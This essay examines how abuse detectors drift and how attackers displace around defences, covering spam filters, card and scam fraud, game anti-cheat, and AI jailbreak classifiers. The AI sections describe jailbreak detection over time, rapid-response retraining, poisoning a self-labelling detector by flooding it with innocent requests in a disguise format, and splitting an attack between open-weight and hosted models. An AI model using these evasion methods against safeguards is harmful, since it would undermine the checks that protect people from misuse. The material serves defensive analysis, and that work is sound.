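A spam filter can score a message by adding up, for each word, the base-10 logarithm of how many times as common the word is in spam as in legitimate mail. It blocks the message if the score is above a threshold. A word that is ten times as common in legitimate mail as in spam lowers the score by one point, so if a message is three points over the threshold, the spammer can get it through by adding three such words.

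The simulated spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that will get a message through, and makes them only if they cost less than a delivered message is worth. In the main experiment, each added word cost one unit and a delivered message was worth 20. The experiment used 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages before the spammer added words and all 481 afterwards.

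The team then built a filter to anticipate these changes. When a message looks innocent, the filter calculates which spam messages the spammer could have turned into it with the least effort, and adds their probability to the evidence that the message is spam. This filter missed 93 of the disguised messages and blocked no legitimate ones. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead of adding new ones, it missed 164 messages, while the ordinary filter missed 408.

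These results depend on each side knowing the other's costs and on the spammer knowing exactly how the original filter works. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, call such perfect knowledge unrealistic. But they show that an attacker can use test messages to learn enough about simple filters to evade them, which is one reason to limit what attackers can learn from visible blocks.

Dalvi and colleagues also ran the contest between spammer and filter for many rounds, and it never settled. The spammer added innocent words, and the retrained filter began to associate those words with spam. The spammer then stopped using them, so they began to look innocent again and the cycle repeated. Something similar happens in video games. Koskinas reports that European cheaters have gone back to an older kind of kernel cheat that uses stolen or fraudulent software certificates. A defender who discards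 old detections to make room for new ones may therefore have to rebuild the old ones.

### Reacting and anticipating

A defender can wait for each new attack and respond to it, or look for likely attacks before releasing the detector. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, call these approaches reactive and proactive, and illustrate the reactive one with image spam.

In 2005, spammers began putting their messages in images, which text-only filters couldn't read. Defenders responded by storing fingerprints of known spam images and using software to read the text in new ones. Spammers then added random specks and lines, which changed the fingerprints and made the text harder for software to read. The altered images looked much like CAPTCHAs. Defenders next trained classifiers on the general appearance of the images. Image spam has since declined, but spammers moved on to other tricks.

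A proactive defender would have listed ways to get an advert past a text filter, tried them, and fixed the worst weaknesses before release. The list might well have included putting the advert in a picture. The spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' experiments could not do this, because the researchers allowed only added words and synonyms. A defender can calculate the attacker's easiest change only among the changes somebody has thought to include.

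AI companies already pay people to attack their classifiers before release. They still need to respond to new attacks afterwards, because thousands of users will try things that a few hundred testers did not.

### Labels that arrive late

To retrain a detector, the defender needs recent examples labelled as abusive or legitimate. Card companies get many of these from chargebacks, but only after a delay. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2022) measured the delay in a working fraud system. The card company had blocked only 1% of defrauded cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day. It blocked most within a week to ten days, and some cardholders reported frauds weeks later. At that rate, if thieves start using a new method on 1,000 cards on Monday morning, the company may know of about 300 by Tuesday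 morning.

Investigators label some payments sooner, but only those the current detector ranks as riskiest, so they may also miss a completely new kind of fraud. Payments that nobody has disputed after about a month go into the training data as genuine, including any frauds the cardholder never noticed.

Declined payments cause a different problem. They never lead to a chargeback, so the bank may never learn whether it stopped a thief or a customer. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes labels that are missing because of the detector's own decision, as here, from labels that are merely late. Late labels give an accurate but outdated picture of how well a detector works, while missing ones can bias that picture permanently.

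Dal Pozzolo and colleagues made better use of the labels that do arrive by training one classifier only on the investigators' recent findings and another only on the older, much larger set of settled payments, then averaging their scores. If they had mixed the two sets, the older payments would have outweighed the investigators' findings. To test the method against sudden change, they joined payments from non-consecutive months. At the join, the share of the 100 most suspicious cards that were fraudulent fell by 7.7% with the combined method and by 12.5% with the classifier trained only on settled payments.

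They also tried a standard correction for biased samples, which gives less weight to the kinds of cases that investigators check most often. This made the alerts worse because investigators mostly check cases that look like fraud, which are the most useful examples.

Payments made during the delay can help show whether an earlier one was fraudulent. About 90% of defrauded cards had another payment within a day of the first fraud, and Nguyen and colleagues' detector improved when it could use these later payments. A purchase in a foreign country looks suspicious on its own, but a week of meals and museum tickets in the same city afterwards suggests a holiday. An AI company reviewing a doubtful conversation could likewise look at what the user asked next.

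### Ten months of jailbreaks

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly a jailbreak detector goes out of date. The researchers used 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They took about 900 of the jailbreaks from internet forums and checked them by hand. They simulated the other 3,000 from the records of JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on which jailbreaks worked. For each day, they drew ten jailbreaks at random, favouring those with the most votes or those gaining votes fastest. They then added a harmful question to any jailbreak that lacked one.

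The share of jailbreaks missed by a detector trained on the first month rose steadily, from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. The team compared it with two detectors retrained every week. One used correct labels for all the new requests, which would be far too expensive in practice. The other used self-labelling, in which last week's detector labels the new requests and the team trains the next version as if those labels were correct.

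| Training method | Jailbreaks missed when 1% of harmless requests are flagged | Jailbreaks missed when 0.1% are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| First month only | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly with correct labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly with its own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Self-labelling worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly enough for each week's detector to recognise almost all of the new ones, so nearly all its labels were right. Retraining monthly worked as well as retraining weekly. *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* (2009) had already described a blog spam filter that could detect when its performance was declining and retrain without human help.

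However, the method needs enough correctly labelled data to start with. When the team had only one week of it, the self-labelled detector missed 2.5% of jailbreaks at the 1% false positive rate, slightly more than the 2.0% missed by a detector the team never updated. The team ran this comparison only once, so the difference may be luck, but self-labelling clearly hadn't helped. The self-labelled detector also lost accuracy when the team tried to save money by retraining it on only the half of the data it was least sure about.

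Self-labelling also failed against a completely new kind of attack. The team tested the self-labelled detector against two programs that automatically search for text that breaks a model's safety training. It caught only 10% of one program's successful attacks and 14% of the other's.

*JailbreaksOverTime* proposes finding such attacks with a second system that tests what a suspicious input does. When a model gives a harmful answer, the system separates the possible jailbreak from the harmful question. It then attaches the jailbreak to ten other harmful questions and sends them to a small model. If the answers include at least five different kinds of harm, the input is almost certainly a universal jailbreak. The system caught 51% and 79% of the successful attacks from the two programs. But it starts only after a model has given a harmful answer, so it is more useful for updating a detector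 than for stopping the first attack.

These figures may understate the problem, because the team assumed that attackers don't know about the detector or try to evade it. The data drifted because the jailbreaks people shared changed over time, and people had presumably adapted many of them to ChatGPT's own safety training. More recent work often makes the same assumption. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), for example, tests detectors only against published jailbreaks from attackers who don't adapt.

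### Updating within a day

Monthly retraining may be enough for gradual drift, but a new attack technique calls for a much faster response. A company can retrain a detector much more often than the large model it protects, because the detector is a separate, smaller classifier.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a defender can learn from one successful example of each of six jailbreaking techniques. A language model wrote up to 1,000 variations on each example, applying the same technique to other harmful requests. The researchers then used these variations and a set of harmless requests to retrain a classifier that checks what users send.

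For every 1,000 attacks of each kind that would have succeeded before the update, about four still worked if they used the same techniques the defence had learned from, and about 64 if they used variants it hadn't seen. In one case, the defence had learned from requests written in a simple letter-substitution code, and the new variant used Morse code. The team had reset the classifier's threshold to avoid refusing more requests overall, so the improvement didn't come simply from blocking more. Without the generated variations, 12% of attacks succeeded on average across both sets, compared with 1.3% with the full number of variations.

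Sangfor, a Chinese security company, has used a similar method in a product since April 2026. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), written partly by Sangfor employees, describes how the company updates a small classifier that screens conversations for business customers. Once staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples, language models write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. When the threat is a new topic, such as advice on illegal gambling, the harmless examples are on the same topic. Otherwise, the classifier might learn to block every mention of gambling, including advice on how to stop.

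An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours under the old manual process. In its first two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. The update time seems to count from when staff confirm a threat, so attackers may already have been using the method for days.

Even 16 hours is too long for some attacks, such as the one in which criminals took over a company's cloud systems in three hours. Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response, like other kinds of detection, suits cases where each failure does little harm or the attacker needs to use the model for a long time. But even after a dangerous answer has got out, an update can stop other people from getting it with the same trick.

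### When nobody complains

The older fields' methods are hard to apply to AI mainly because victims of misuse, unlike defrauded cardholders, rarely report it to the company that could stop it. Victims seldom know that a model was involved, and somebody who obtained dangerous instructions has no reason to complain. In games, a player who loses to a cheater can report the account. Riot tells players when it has banned somebody they reported, which Koskinas expects to make later reports more accurate.

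The people who complain to an AI company are mostly honest users whose requests it refused. Their complaints are valuable but reveal only wrongful refusals. A company that adjusts its detector mainly in response to them will gradually loosen it without learning how much more misuse it is missing.

Treating unreported cases as harmless is also riskier for an AI company than for a bank. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are abusive and the detector catches 90. If the company labels all the other conversations harmless, the next version trains on ten mislabelled abusive conversations and may become slightly worse at recognising that kind of abuse. Banks make this mistake too, but many cardholders correct it within weeks by reporting the fraud. Self-labelling has the same weakness, because any abuse the detector misses enters the training data as harmless.

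AI companies can replace some of the missing reports:

- **Slower checks on past answers.** Peng and colleagues assume that a company can recognise a harmful answer after sending it, using checks that are too slow or expensive to run during the conversation. The answer may also be easier to judge than a disguised request.
- **People who look for new attacks.** Sangfor's staff collect them from customers, internal testers, research papers and security forums. One of its customers, a bank, noticed that the classifier was letting through requests for help with gambling. Business customers can play part of the cardholder's role because they see their own users' requests, though a customer set up for abuse won't report itself.
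- **Signs that the traffic has changed.** Sangfor's system looks for conversations unlike anything in its training data and alerts staff when it finds a group of at least 30. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) similarly tries to detect when a new source of jailbreaks appears, without deciding whether any one request succeeded.

These methods are better at finding popular attacks than rare ones. A jailbreak that spreads through a forum will soon produce 30 similar conversations, but one that a careful attacker keeps private and uses five times won't, even though that attacker may be more dangerous than the people using the forum's jailbreak.

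### Poisoned feedback and automatic variation

When a detector learns from what users do, attackers can try to manipulate its training data. Biggio and Roli call this poisoning, and distinguish it from evasion, in which the attacker only disguises an input to a detector that has already been trained. To poison a detector, a spammer with thousands of email accounts could mark his own messages as "not spam", and a group of cheaters could report honest opponents.

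Self-labelling, in which a detector's own labels are used to train its next version, would be especially easy to exploit. Suppose an attacker invents a way of wrapping requests in a fictional legal document. He first sends 5,000 innocent questions in that format. The detector correctly labels them harmless, and the next version trains on them. When he then uses the same format to ask how to make a weapon, the new version may miss the request because it has learned to associate the format with harmless questions.

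A company can limit the damage by restricting how many training examples come from any one account, though an attacker with cheap accounts can spread the examples among them. It can also test every new version of the detector before release on a fixed set of hand-labelled examples that users cannot influence, including old attacks. If a version does worse, the company can keep the previous one while staff find out why. These checks protect against poisoned updates but somewhat slow the response to new attacks.

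Attackers can also use AI to change their methods faster. One of Peng and colleagues' six techniques uses a language model to keep rewriting a request until the target model answers it. The defenders generated their training examples in much the same way, so both sides benefit from better models. But an attacker needs only one variation that works, so the defender has to block nearly all of them. If an updated detector blocks 99% of new variations, a program that tries 1,000 will still get about ten through.

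Fast updates therefore work best when each attempt costs the attacker money. If the company closes an account after ten blocked requests, the attacker will use up about ten accounts for each success. That costs $50 at $5 per account, but only $1 at ten cents. Checking the model's answers also helps, because the attacker still needs usable instructions however a program rewords the request. Attackers have already tried to get round this by having the model answer in coded language, so the detector that checks answers needs updating too.

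## Where attackers go when a defence works

An attacker who can't get past an improved defence may give up, or may move the same abuse to another method, target or place that the defence doesn't cover. This movement is called displacement. A company that looks only at its own records will see the same drop in either case.

To tell them apart, a defender has to examine the places where the abuse would most likely go:

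share displaced = extra abuse elsewhere / abuse prevented in the defended area

The fraud a defence prevents and the fraud it displaces are both measured against what would have happened without it. Suppose a new defence prevents $100 million of fraud in shops, and online fraud then rises by $90 million. If online fraud would have grown by $60 million anyway, the defence displaced only $30 million, which is 30% of what it prevented rather than 90%. Nobody can observe that background growth, so every estimate of displacement depends on an assumption about it. Payments provide the best evidence, because banks also count fraud in the channels that a defence doesn't cover.

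### Chip cards and online fraud

A card's magnetic stripe holds the same data every time, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip generates a new code for each payment, which makes copied data nearly useless in a chip reader. In October 2015, American card networks moved the loss from counterfeit cards onto shops without chip readers. Chip payments grew from 3.2% of in-person card spending in 2015 to 26.4% in 2016. Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018), in *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, compared fraud in the two years:

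| US card fraud | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| In person | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion |
| Remote (online, phone or mail) | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion |
| In person, per $1,000 spent | $1.22 | $0.93 |
| Remote, per $1,000 spent | $1.54 | $1.87 |

In-person fraud fell by $0.77 billion and remote fraud rose by $1.17 billion. The study's other figures imply a remote fraud rate for 2015 and growth of about 11% in remote spending. At the 2015 rate, that growth would have added roughly $0.37 billion of fraud, which leaves $0.80 billion of extra remote fraud. In-person spending also grew a little, so shops avoided about $0.88 billion of fraud. By this estimate, about 90% of the prevented fraud moved to remote payments.

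Even that is probably too high, because it assumes that the remote fraud rate would have stayed flat without chips. Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, found that the rate for ordinary debit cards rose gradually over a decade, without the surge that many other countries saw after adopting chips. According to the Kansas City Fed, the rate on networks such as Visa and Mastercard had already risen by more than 20 cents per $1,000 just before the switch to chips. Hayashi's figures exclude credit cards, whose fraud rates may have followed a different pattern.

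American thieves may also have had little need to move. Hayashi (2025) found in *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States* that counterfeit fraud on those same debit networks fell from 90 cents per $1,000 of in-person spending in 2015 to 66 cents in 2017, but was back at 91 cents by 2021. The rate in France and Australia was about one cent. Criminals can damage the chip on a counterfeit card to make the reader fall back on the stripe, and American petrol stations did not become liable for counterfeit fraud until October 2020. Hayashi (2026) reports that in-person fraud rates on these networks fell between 2021 and 2023, while online rates kept rising.

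Britain adopted chips earlier, and with PINs. *Future of US Fraud in Post-EMV Environment* (King, 2019) reports that counterfeit losses on British cards had dropped to £47.6 million by 2010 and £24.2 million by 2017, but losses on lost and stolen cards more than doubled over those seven years. Counterfeit losses were £4.7 million in 2025, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade association. Criminals typically use counterfeit cards in countries without chip and PIN, so losses kept falling as more countries adopted it and criminals had fewer places to use them.

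### Checking the payer, then tricking the payer

Europe protects remote payments with strong customer authentication, which requires two kinds of proof, such as a password and a code sent to the payer's phone. A joint report by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank found that in 2024, the fraud rate by value for card payments within the European Economic Area was twice as high without this check as with it. Banks may skip the check on payments they consider low-risk, so the comparison may understate its effect.

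Card fraud rates were about 17 times higher for payments to merchants whose bank was outside the EEA, where the check may not be compulsory, than for domestic payments. Some criminals probably switched to these payments to avoid the check, but such payments may always have been riskier. The full European data begin in 2022, after the rules took effect, so they don't allow a clean before-and-after comparison.

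In Britain, losses from remote purchases hardly changed between 2016 and 2025, from £432 million to £424 million, but the number of cases more than doubled, from 1.4 million to 3.2 million. The average loss per case fell from £300 to £132. UK Finance reports that criminals now trick cardholders into reading out their one-time codes, then use the codes to make a purchase or add the card to a digital wallet. Across all types of card fraud, losses fell from 8.4p to 5.7p per £100 spent. Risk fell, but the total in pounds changed little because people spend much more by card.

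Criminals can avoid impersonating the payer by persuading the payer to send the money. In the EEA, fraud by bank transfer rose by 24% to €2.5 billion in 2024, while card fraud rose by 4% to €1.3 billion. The share of transfer fraud that involved manipulating the payer grew from 65% to 74%. That kind of fraud rose by about €0.5 billion, while other transfer fraud fell by less than €0.1 billion, so criminals switching from other transfer fraud to manipulation can explain only a small part of that year's rise. Some may have moved from card fraud in earlier years, and some of the growth was probably unrelated to the new checks.

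The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) still considers strong authentication effective against the fraud it was designed to stop. But the newer scams take more money each time they succeed. The average fraudulent transfer was €2,155, compared with €76 for a fraudulent card payment, so a criminal who replaces 20 card frauds with one successful scam increases the total loss.

British scams changed in a similar way. In one group, the victim means to pay a real payee, such as a solicitor, but a criminal supplies different account details. Banks can catch some of these scams by checking whether the name matches the account. Losses from this group fell by about £21 million in 2025. In the other group, the victim pays the intended recipient, but for an investment or product that doesn't exist, so a name check is little help. Losses from this group rose by about £113 million. Even if the whole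 £21 million had moved from the first group to the second, most of the increase would need another explanation.

### Making the banks pay

Banks usually refund card fraud, but have often treated a transfer as the customer's responsibility if the customer approved it. This gives them less reason to prevent transfer fraud. In the EEA, customers bore about 85% of the losses from transfer fraud in 2024, compared with 38% for card fraud.

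Since October 2024, Britain has required banks and other payment firms to reimburse eligible victims of authorised push payment scams, in which a criminal tricks somebody into sending a transfer. Victims can get back up to £85,000 per claim, and the firm that received the money pays half. The receiving firm is well placed to detect money mules because it holds their accounts, but it previously had little financial reason to look for them.

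Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the payments regulator, examined the rule's first year. Scam losses over Faster Payments, Britain's near-instant transfer system, were about 21% (£73 million a year) lower than in 2023. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut their rates by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut theirs by at most 23%. Extreme figures tend to move back towards the average anyway, so this pattern exaggerates the rule's effect. But firms said in interviews that the rule had influenced their spending, and one thought the industry had become more responsive "because we have to pay people out".

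Some of the fraud probably moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Losses on international transfers from personal accounts had been fairly stable until 2023, then rose from £21 million to £60 million by 2025. If the rule caused all the increase, it displaced just over half of the £73 million. Scams through cryptocurrency exchanges also grew, from about £59 million to £153 million, but they had been growing since spring 2023, well before the rule took effect. Frontier Economics says it can't estimate how much the rule contributed. Many of the cryptocurrency losses are already in its overall figure, so subtracting them would count them twice.

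Whether the rule is worth its cost depends on this uncertain share. Frontier Economics puts the extra cost to payment firms at £44 million to £56 million a year. The £73 million reduction exceeds that cost if none of it was displacement, but if £39 million was, the net reduction is £34 million, which is less than the cost. Scams might also have grown without the rule, in which case it prevented more than £73 million.

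UK Finance's figures seem to contradict the evaluation, because they show authorised scam losses rising by 19% in 2025, to £576 million. The figures differ mostly because of timing. Frontier Economics counted scams by payment date and included only those that victims reported within six months, while UK Finance counts claims when firms close them. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so UK Finance (2026) objects that the evaluation undercounts slow scams. If criminals moved from fake online shops to long-running investment schemes, the evaluation would record part of that move as a reduction in scams.

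Victims have benefited even if some criminals moved. Firms reimbursed 65% of scam losses after the rule took effect, up from 54% before. They reimbursed 88% of losses within the rule's scope, or £316 million in the 18 months to March 2026, according to the regulator, the PSR (2026). The PSR planned a formal consultation on changes for December 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, 2026). The consumer group Which? (2026) has pointed to sharp growth in two types of payment the rule does not cover, international transfers and transfers within the same bank.

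Moving a loss to another business doesn't always reduce it. After the American chip rules, merchants' losses on debit networks of the Visa and Mastercard type rose to 79 cents per $1,000 of in-person spending by 2021. Card issuers' losses fell to 43 cents, but total in-person fraud on those networks rose. A shop can install a chip reader, but it can't require a PIN on a card that works without one. Banks object to a similar arrangement for scams. Only payment firms have to reimburse victims, although 66% of cases start online and another 17% through phone networks, according to UK Finance.

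### Expensive hardware and crude cheats

Vanguard, Riot's kernel-level anti-cheat software, made it harder for cheat programs running on the player's computer to read *Valorant*'s memory. Koskinas reports that many North American cheaters moved to direct memory access (DMA) cards, hardware that reads the game's memory and can cost more than $1,000. Brazilian cheaters preferred pixelbots, which use only what is on the screen, so they can improve aim but can't find an opponent behind a wall.

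Either way, the cheaters had to pay more or accept a weaker cheat. Koskinas doesn't say how many switched and how many stopped. Regions also differ in other ways, such as South Korea's identity-based bans, so Vanguard may not be the only reason cheaters chose the cheats they did.

Riot then turned to hardware security. Modern computers have a security feature, the IOMMU, that controls which parts of memory each device can read. Sheep Esports' *VALORANT* describes a flaw in this protection that Riot disclosed in December 2025. Some motherboards showed the protection as active at start-up when it wasn't, which gave a hardware cheat a brief chance to load hidden code before Vanguard loaded. Manufacturers released fixes, and Riot said it would require some players to install them. It was also considering requiring them for everyone in the top ranks.

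In May 2026, accounts connected with cheating claimed that an update to Riot's Vanguard had blocked most DMA cards disguised as storage drives. One claimed that a blocked card stayed unusable, even outside the game, until its owner reinstalled Windows. PC Gamer's *Riot taunts would-be hackers using physical hardware to cheat* (2026) recounts that Riot congratulated the owners on their "brand new $6k paperweight". Some people accused Riot of destroying players' equipment.

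Riot denied that Vanguard damages hardware and said it only enforces IOMMU protection on accounts it has identified as using DMA cards (Boukneter, 2026, *Riot responds to cheating claims about Vanguard blocking DMA devices*). If a card keeps trying to read protected memory, the computer may become unstable, which Riot described as expected behaviour. Owners may be able to use the card outside *Valorant* by turning the protection off, but they can't play Riot's games with it.

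Without figures for hardware cheating before and after the update, it is unclear how many owners gave up. An owner who has spent $6,000 has a strong reason to look for a way round the block. But the next buyer may decide against a card that an update could make useless for *Valorant* within weeks.

### Moving to another AI company

Switching AI models is much easier than buying new hardware. If one model refuses a request, the user can paste it into another within seconds, much as the operator of the covert research platform did.

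An attacker needs only one model that is good enough for the job, so the least careful company can undo much of what the others achieve. Suppose five companies each stop 99% of attempts to plan a certain kind of intrusion, and a sixth, with an equally capable model, stops half. An attacker who tries all six will soon settle on the sixth. If the other five improve to 99.9%, the number of intrusions will barely change, although each of the five will record a tenfold drop in successful misuse.

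Companies could test for this together. When one introduces a new block, the others could check whether the same kind of request becomes more common on their services over the next few days. A sudden rise at the companies with weaker safeguards would suggest displacement, while a steady rise everywhere would look more like general growth. The companies would need to share only counts for each category of misuse, not customers' names or conversations. The test would miss anyone who moved to a model outside the group.

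### Dividing the work between models

An attacker can also use several models for one project. For example, they could use an open-weight model to plan an intrusion and break it into ordinary programming tasks, then send the hardest tasks to a stronger hosted model and combine the results with the open-weight model. The company hosting the stronger model would see only requests that an honest programmer might make.

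Suppose an attack has ten steps, all of which have to succeed. A hosted model completes each step 90% of the time, and an open-weight model completes each one 50% of the time. The hosted model alone would finish the attack 35% of the time, and the open-weight model alone only 0.1%. If the hosted model's safeguards block just the two steps that reveal the attack's purpose, the attacker can use the open-weight model for those two and the hosted model for the other eight, and would succeed 11% of the time.

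In this example, the safeguards cut the attacker's chances by about two-thirds. A company that assumed the attacker could use only the open-weight model would expect a reduction of more than 99%. When a company tests its safeguards, it should therefore give the testers a good open-weight model as well and let them retry failed steps, since real attackers can.

### When the developer can't see the user

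When people run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer can't monitor their conversations, ban them, withdraw their copies or make them install an update. Companies that host such models can monitor and ban their customers, but an attacker with enough computing power doesn't need a host. The developer therefore has to build in any protection before release.

Developers can leave material about cyberattacks out of a model's training data. Suppose this lowers a new model's score on a hacking test from 90% to 80%. The model then fails twice as much of the test. But if the developer's previous model scored only 30%, attackers who switch to the new one still gain 50 percentage points, far more than the 10 that the filtering removed.

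A model that is very good at programming can probably work out much of what was filtered out of its training data about hacking. Users can also train the model further on hacking material, much of which is public. That should take more effort than undoing a model's training to refuse, which researchers did to some older open-weight models for under $200. The filtering also makes the model less useful to people who defend computer systems.

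### What a lead of some months is worth

The best open-weight models are some months behind the strongest hosted ones, so pushing attackers from hosted models to open-weight ones can prevent a lot of harm. Suppose 100 intruders use a hosted model, and each breaks into ten networks a month. New safeguards lead 20 of them to give up, and the other 80 move to an open-weight model. With it, each breaks into a quarter as many networks. Break-ins fall from 1,000 a month to 200, even though most of the intruders are still active.

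If open-weight models later become as useful as the hosted model was, the same 80 intruders can break into 800 networks a month. The safeguards will have delayed this, and how much the delay helps depends on what defenders can do in the meantime. A software company can use the strongest hosted models to find and fix security holes before attackers have equally good tools. A hospital with old equipment may take years to install the fixes. For biological weapons, a few months is little time to develop vaccines or extend the screening of DNA orders.

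Open-weight models also keep improving, even if they stay the same number of months behind hosted models. Once an open-weight model can give a novice enough help to build a weapon, blocking that help on a hosted model protects much less. This makes it more important to stop competitors from secretly copying hosted models. If Anthropic is right about the scale of the copying, those networks of false accounts may be shortening its lead.

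A company may also have reason to keep some abusers on its hosted model, where it can observe them. Anthropic could watch what the group in Yemen was asking for, link some of its accounts and ban them. If the group had used an open-weight model from the start, no AI company would have known about it. Strict safeguards can also push away honest users, such as security researchers who tire of mistaken refusals. A company could reasonably tolerate a small propaganda operation for a few weeks while it identifies the people behind it, but doing the same with someone seeking a pathogen would be reckless.

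The case for blocking is strongest when only the newest hosted models can do what the attacker wants. Open-weight models can already write a convincing scam email, so a scammer refused by a hosted model loses very little by switching to one. The company hosting the model can still refuse to help, but it will probably prevent more fraud by telling banks what it knows about the scammer, because they can stop the payment whichever model wrote the email.

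## Measuring whether defenders are gaining ground

Electronic Arts (EA) blocked 327,756 attempts to cheat in *Battlefield 6* in August 2026, almost twice as many as in April. The count alone doesn't show whether EA's defences improved or more people tried to cheat.

Ban counts have the same problem. Suppose a game has 1,000 cheaters and the company bans half of them in one month, then bans 750 cheaters the next month. If there were again 1,000 cheaters and it caught three-quarters of them, 250 remain. If there were 1,500 and it still caught half, 750 remain. Riot set its record for *Valorant* bans just after cheating had surged during its holiday release freeze.

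Faster bans can also raise the count even when the number of cheaters hasn't changed. A cheater who always buys a new account adds three bans a month if each account lasts ten days, and 15 if each lasts two days. Mistaken bans raise the count too. Kicevski (2026) reports in *Apex Legends' Javelin Anti-Cheat Bans 51% More Cheaters and Speeds Up Enforcement* that the game's new kernel-level software bans 51% more cheaters than the old system. Some of that increase is probably a real improvement, but blatant cheaters had also been returning on new accounts, and the developer, Respawn, had to reverse about 1,000 false bans.

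Many companies publish only the number of accounts they ban. Activision banned more than 293,000 accounts in the first half of 2026, according to a company statement quoted in GamesRadar+'s *Call of Duty*. Without an estimate of how many cheaters it missed, outsiders can't judge whether that is a good result. Payment companies do better by reporting fraud per $1,000 spent. In games, researchers can track the price of cheats, and EA has tried to measure what players experience.

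### The match infection rate

The match infection rate is EA's estimate of the share of matches harmed by at least one cheater:

match infection rate = matches with a confirmed or suspected cheater / all matches

EA prefers this measure to ban counts because banning a cheater doesn't help the players whose match is already ruined. It treats the rate as a player's chance of meeting a cheater in any one match. At a rate of 2%, a player has a 33% chance of meeting at least one cheater in 20 matches. At 5%, the chance is 64%.

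The share of matches with a cheater is much higher than the share of players who cheat, because one cheater affects the whole match. If a share c of players cheat, and they join matches of n players at random, the rate is 1 − (1 − c)^n. A 5% rate in 64-player matches means about one player in 1,250 cheats. A 1% rate in ten-player matches, such as *Valorant*'s, means about one in 1,000 does. So Riot could report a much lower rate than EA even if a larger share of its players cheat.

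PC Gamer's *Battlefield 6 explains how its Javelin anticheat system works* reports that some players asked how EA could count the most successful cheaters when it hasn't found them. EA replied that it bans every confirmed cheater, but its cheating rate also includes suspects against whom it has weaker evidence, such as other players' reports or clips on social media. The rate therefore includes some cheaters missing from a ban count, but also some honest players. It still omits cheaters whom nobody suspects, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

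EA revises the rate as it gathers more evidence. It first put the December 31 rate at 3.09% and lowered it to 2.28% a month later. The rate had started December at 2.53%, so the revision turned an apparent rise into a slight fall, unless EA also lowered the starting figure.

Better detection can push the measured rate up even when cheating falls. Suppose cheaters affect 4% of matches and a company notices half of those, so its measured rate is 2%. If cheating then falls to 3% of matches but the company notices three-quarters of those, the measured rate rises to 2.25%. EA's rate rose from 2.38% to 3.60% in January, which EA attributed partly to detecting six more "stealth" cheats, designed to attract few reports. EA's other reason was a new way of speeding up bans, though it didn't explain why faster bans would raise the rate.

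### From launch to the first ranked season

In the week after *Battlefield 6* launched in October 2025, the rate averaged about 2%. It peaked at 2.58% in late November, fluctuated over the winter, and was back up to 2.53% at the start of March.

In the second half of that season, EA released a few detectors aimed at particular cheats but held back most of its new ones for the next season, which began in May. The rate roughly doubled in April, from 2.39% to a peak of 4.95% on April 19, and ended the month at 4.68%. On May 11 it reached 5.61%. EA turned on the new detectors the next day, and by May 19 the rate was down to 3.14%. Cheat makers then switched to faking the security chip, and the rate climbed back to 5.09% by the end of May, a figure EA later revised to 5.52%.

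A measurement on May 19 would have suggested that the new detectors had cut cheating by almost half, but little of that gain was left by the end of the month. Neither measurement alone would have captured the benefit over the whole period. If the cheating rate would have stayed at 5.61% without the detectors, and the actual rate moved in straight lines between the published figures, the detectors lowered it by about 1.4 percentage points on average from May 11 to May 31, or about 14,000 fewer affected matches per million.

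It is harder to judge whether this justified holding the detectors back. Players met more cheaters in April while EA waited. But if EA had released the detectors one at a time, cheat makers might have found a way around each one sooner, and EA would have lost the element of surprise at the start of the ranked season.

### A new calculation and a quieter autumn

The rate kept rising in June and ended the month at 6.59%. EA's staff were suspicious because they knew of no matching change in cheating groups or their tools. They found that part of the increase came from reports against honest players, particularly very skilled ones who spent most of their time in vehicles. One account had reported almost everyone it played with.

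EA therefore changed the calculation, starting with the July figures. It now leaves out players who attract reports over a long period but trigger no other signal and repeatedly pass a manual review. This lowered the figure for the end of June from 6.59% to 4.62%, according to Kicevski's September 2026 article on the July update. About 30% of what had looked like cheating was apparently skilled play. Some of the spring rise may have been false for the same reason.

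EA published a chart of both versions from May to August, so readers can see how much of the drop came from the new definition. EA argues that the change is safe because cheaters rarely last long enough to build up such a record, and most are banned within their first few matches or hours. But that describes only the cheaters EA catches, and a discreet cheater whose program triggers no alarms could last much longer. Only the manual reviews would keep that player in the count.

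The table shows the rate at the end of each month, as EA first published it, and the number of cheating attempts EA blocked. The figures from July onwards come from Kicevski's accounts of EA's updates:

| 2026 | Match infection rate | Attempts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| March | 2.97% | 333,832 |
| April | 4.68% | 168,568 |
| May | 5.09% | 218,695 |
| June | 6.59% (4.62% under the new calculation) | 226,592 |
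| July | 4.76% (new calculation) | 277,649 |
| August | 3.24% (new calculation) | 327,756 |
| September | 3.41% (new calculation) | 439,945 |

In April, EA blocked half as many attempts as in March while the rate rose sharply. From June to September, blocked attempts nearly doubled while the rate fell. In both periods, blocked attempts moved in the opposite direction to players' exposure to cheating. More blocks don't always mean a better defence either, because EA attributed May's increase in blocks mostly to greater activity by cheaters and cheat developers.

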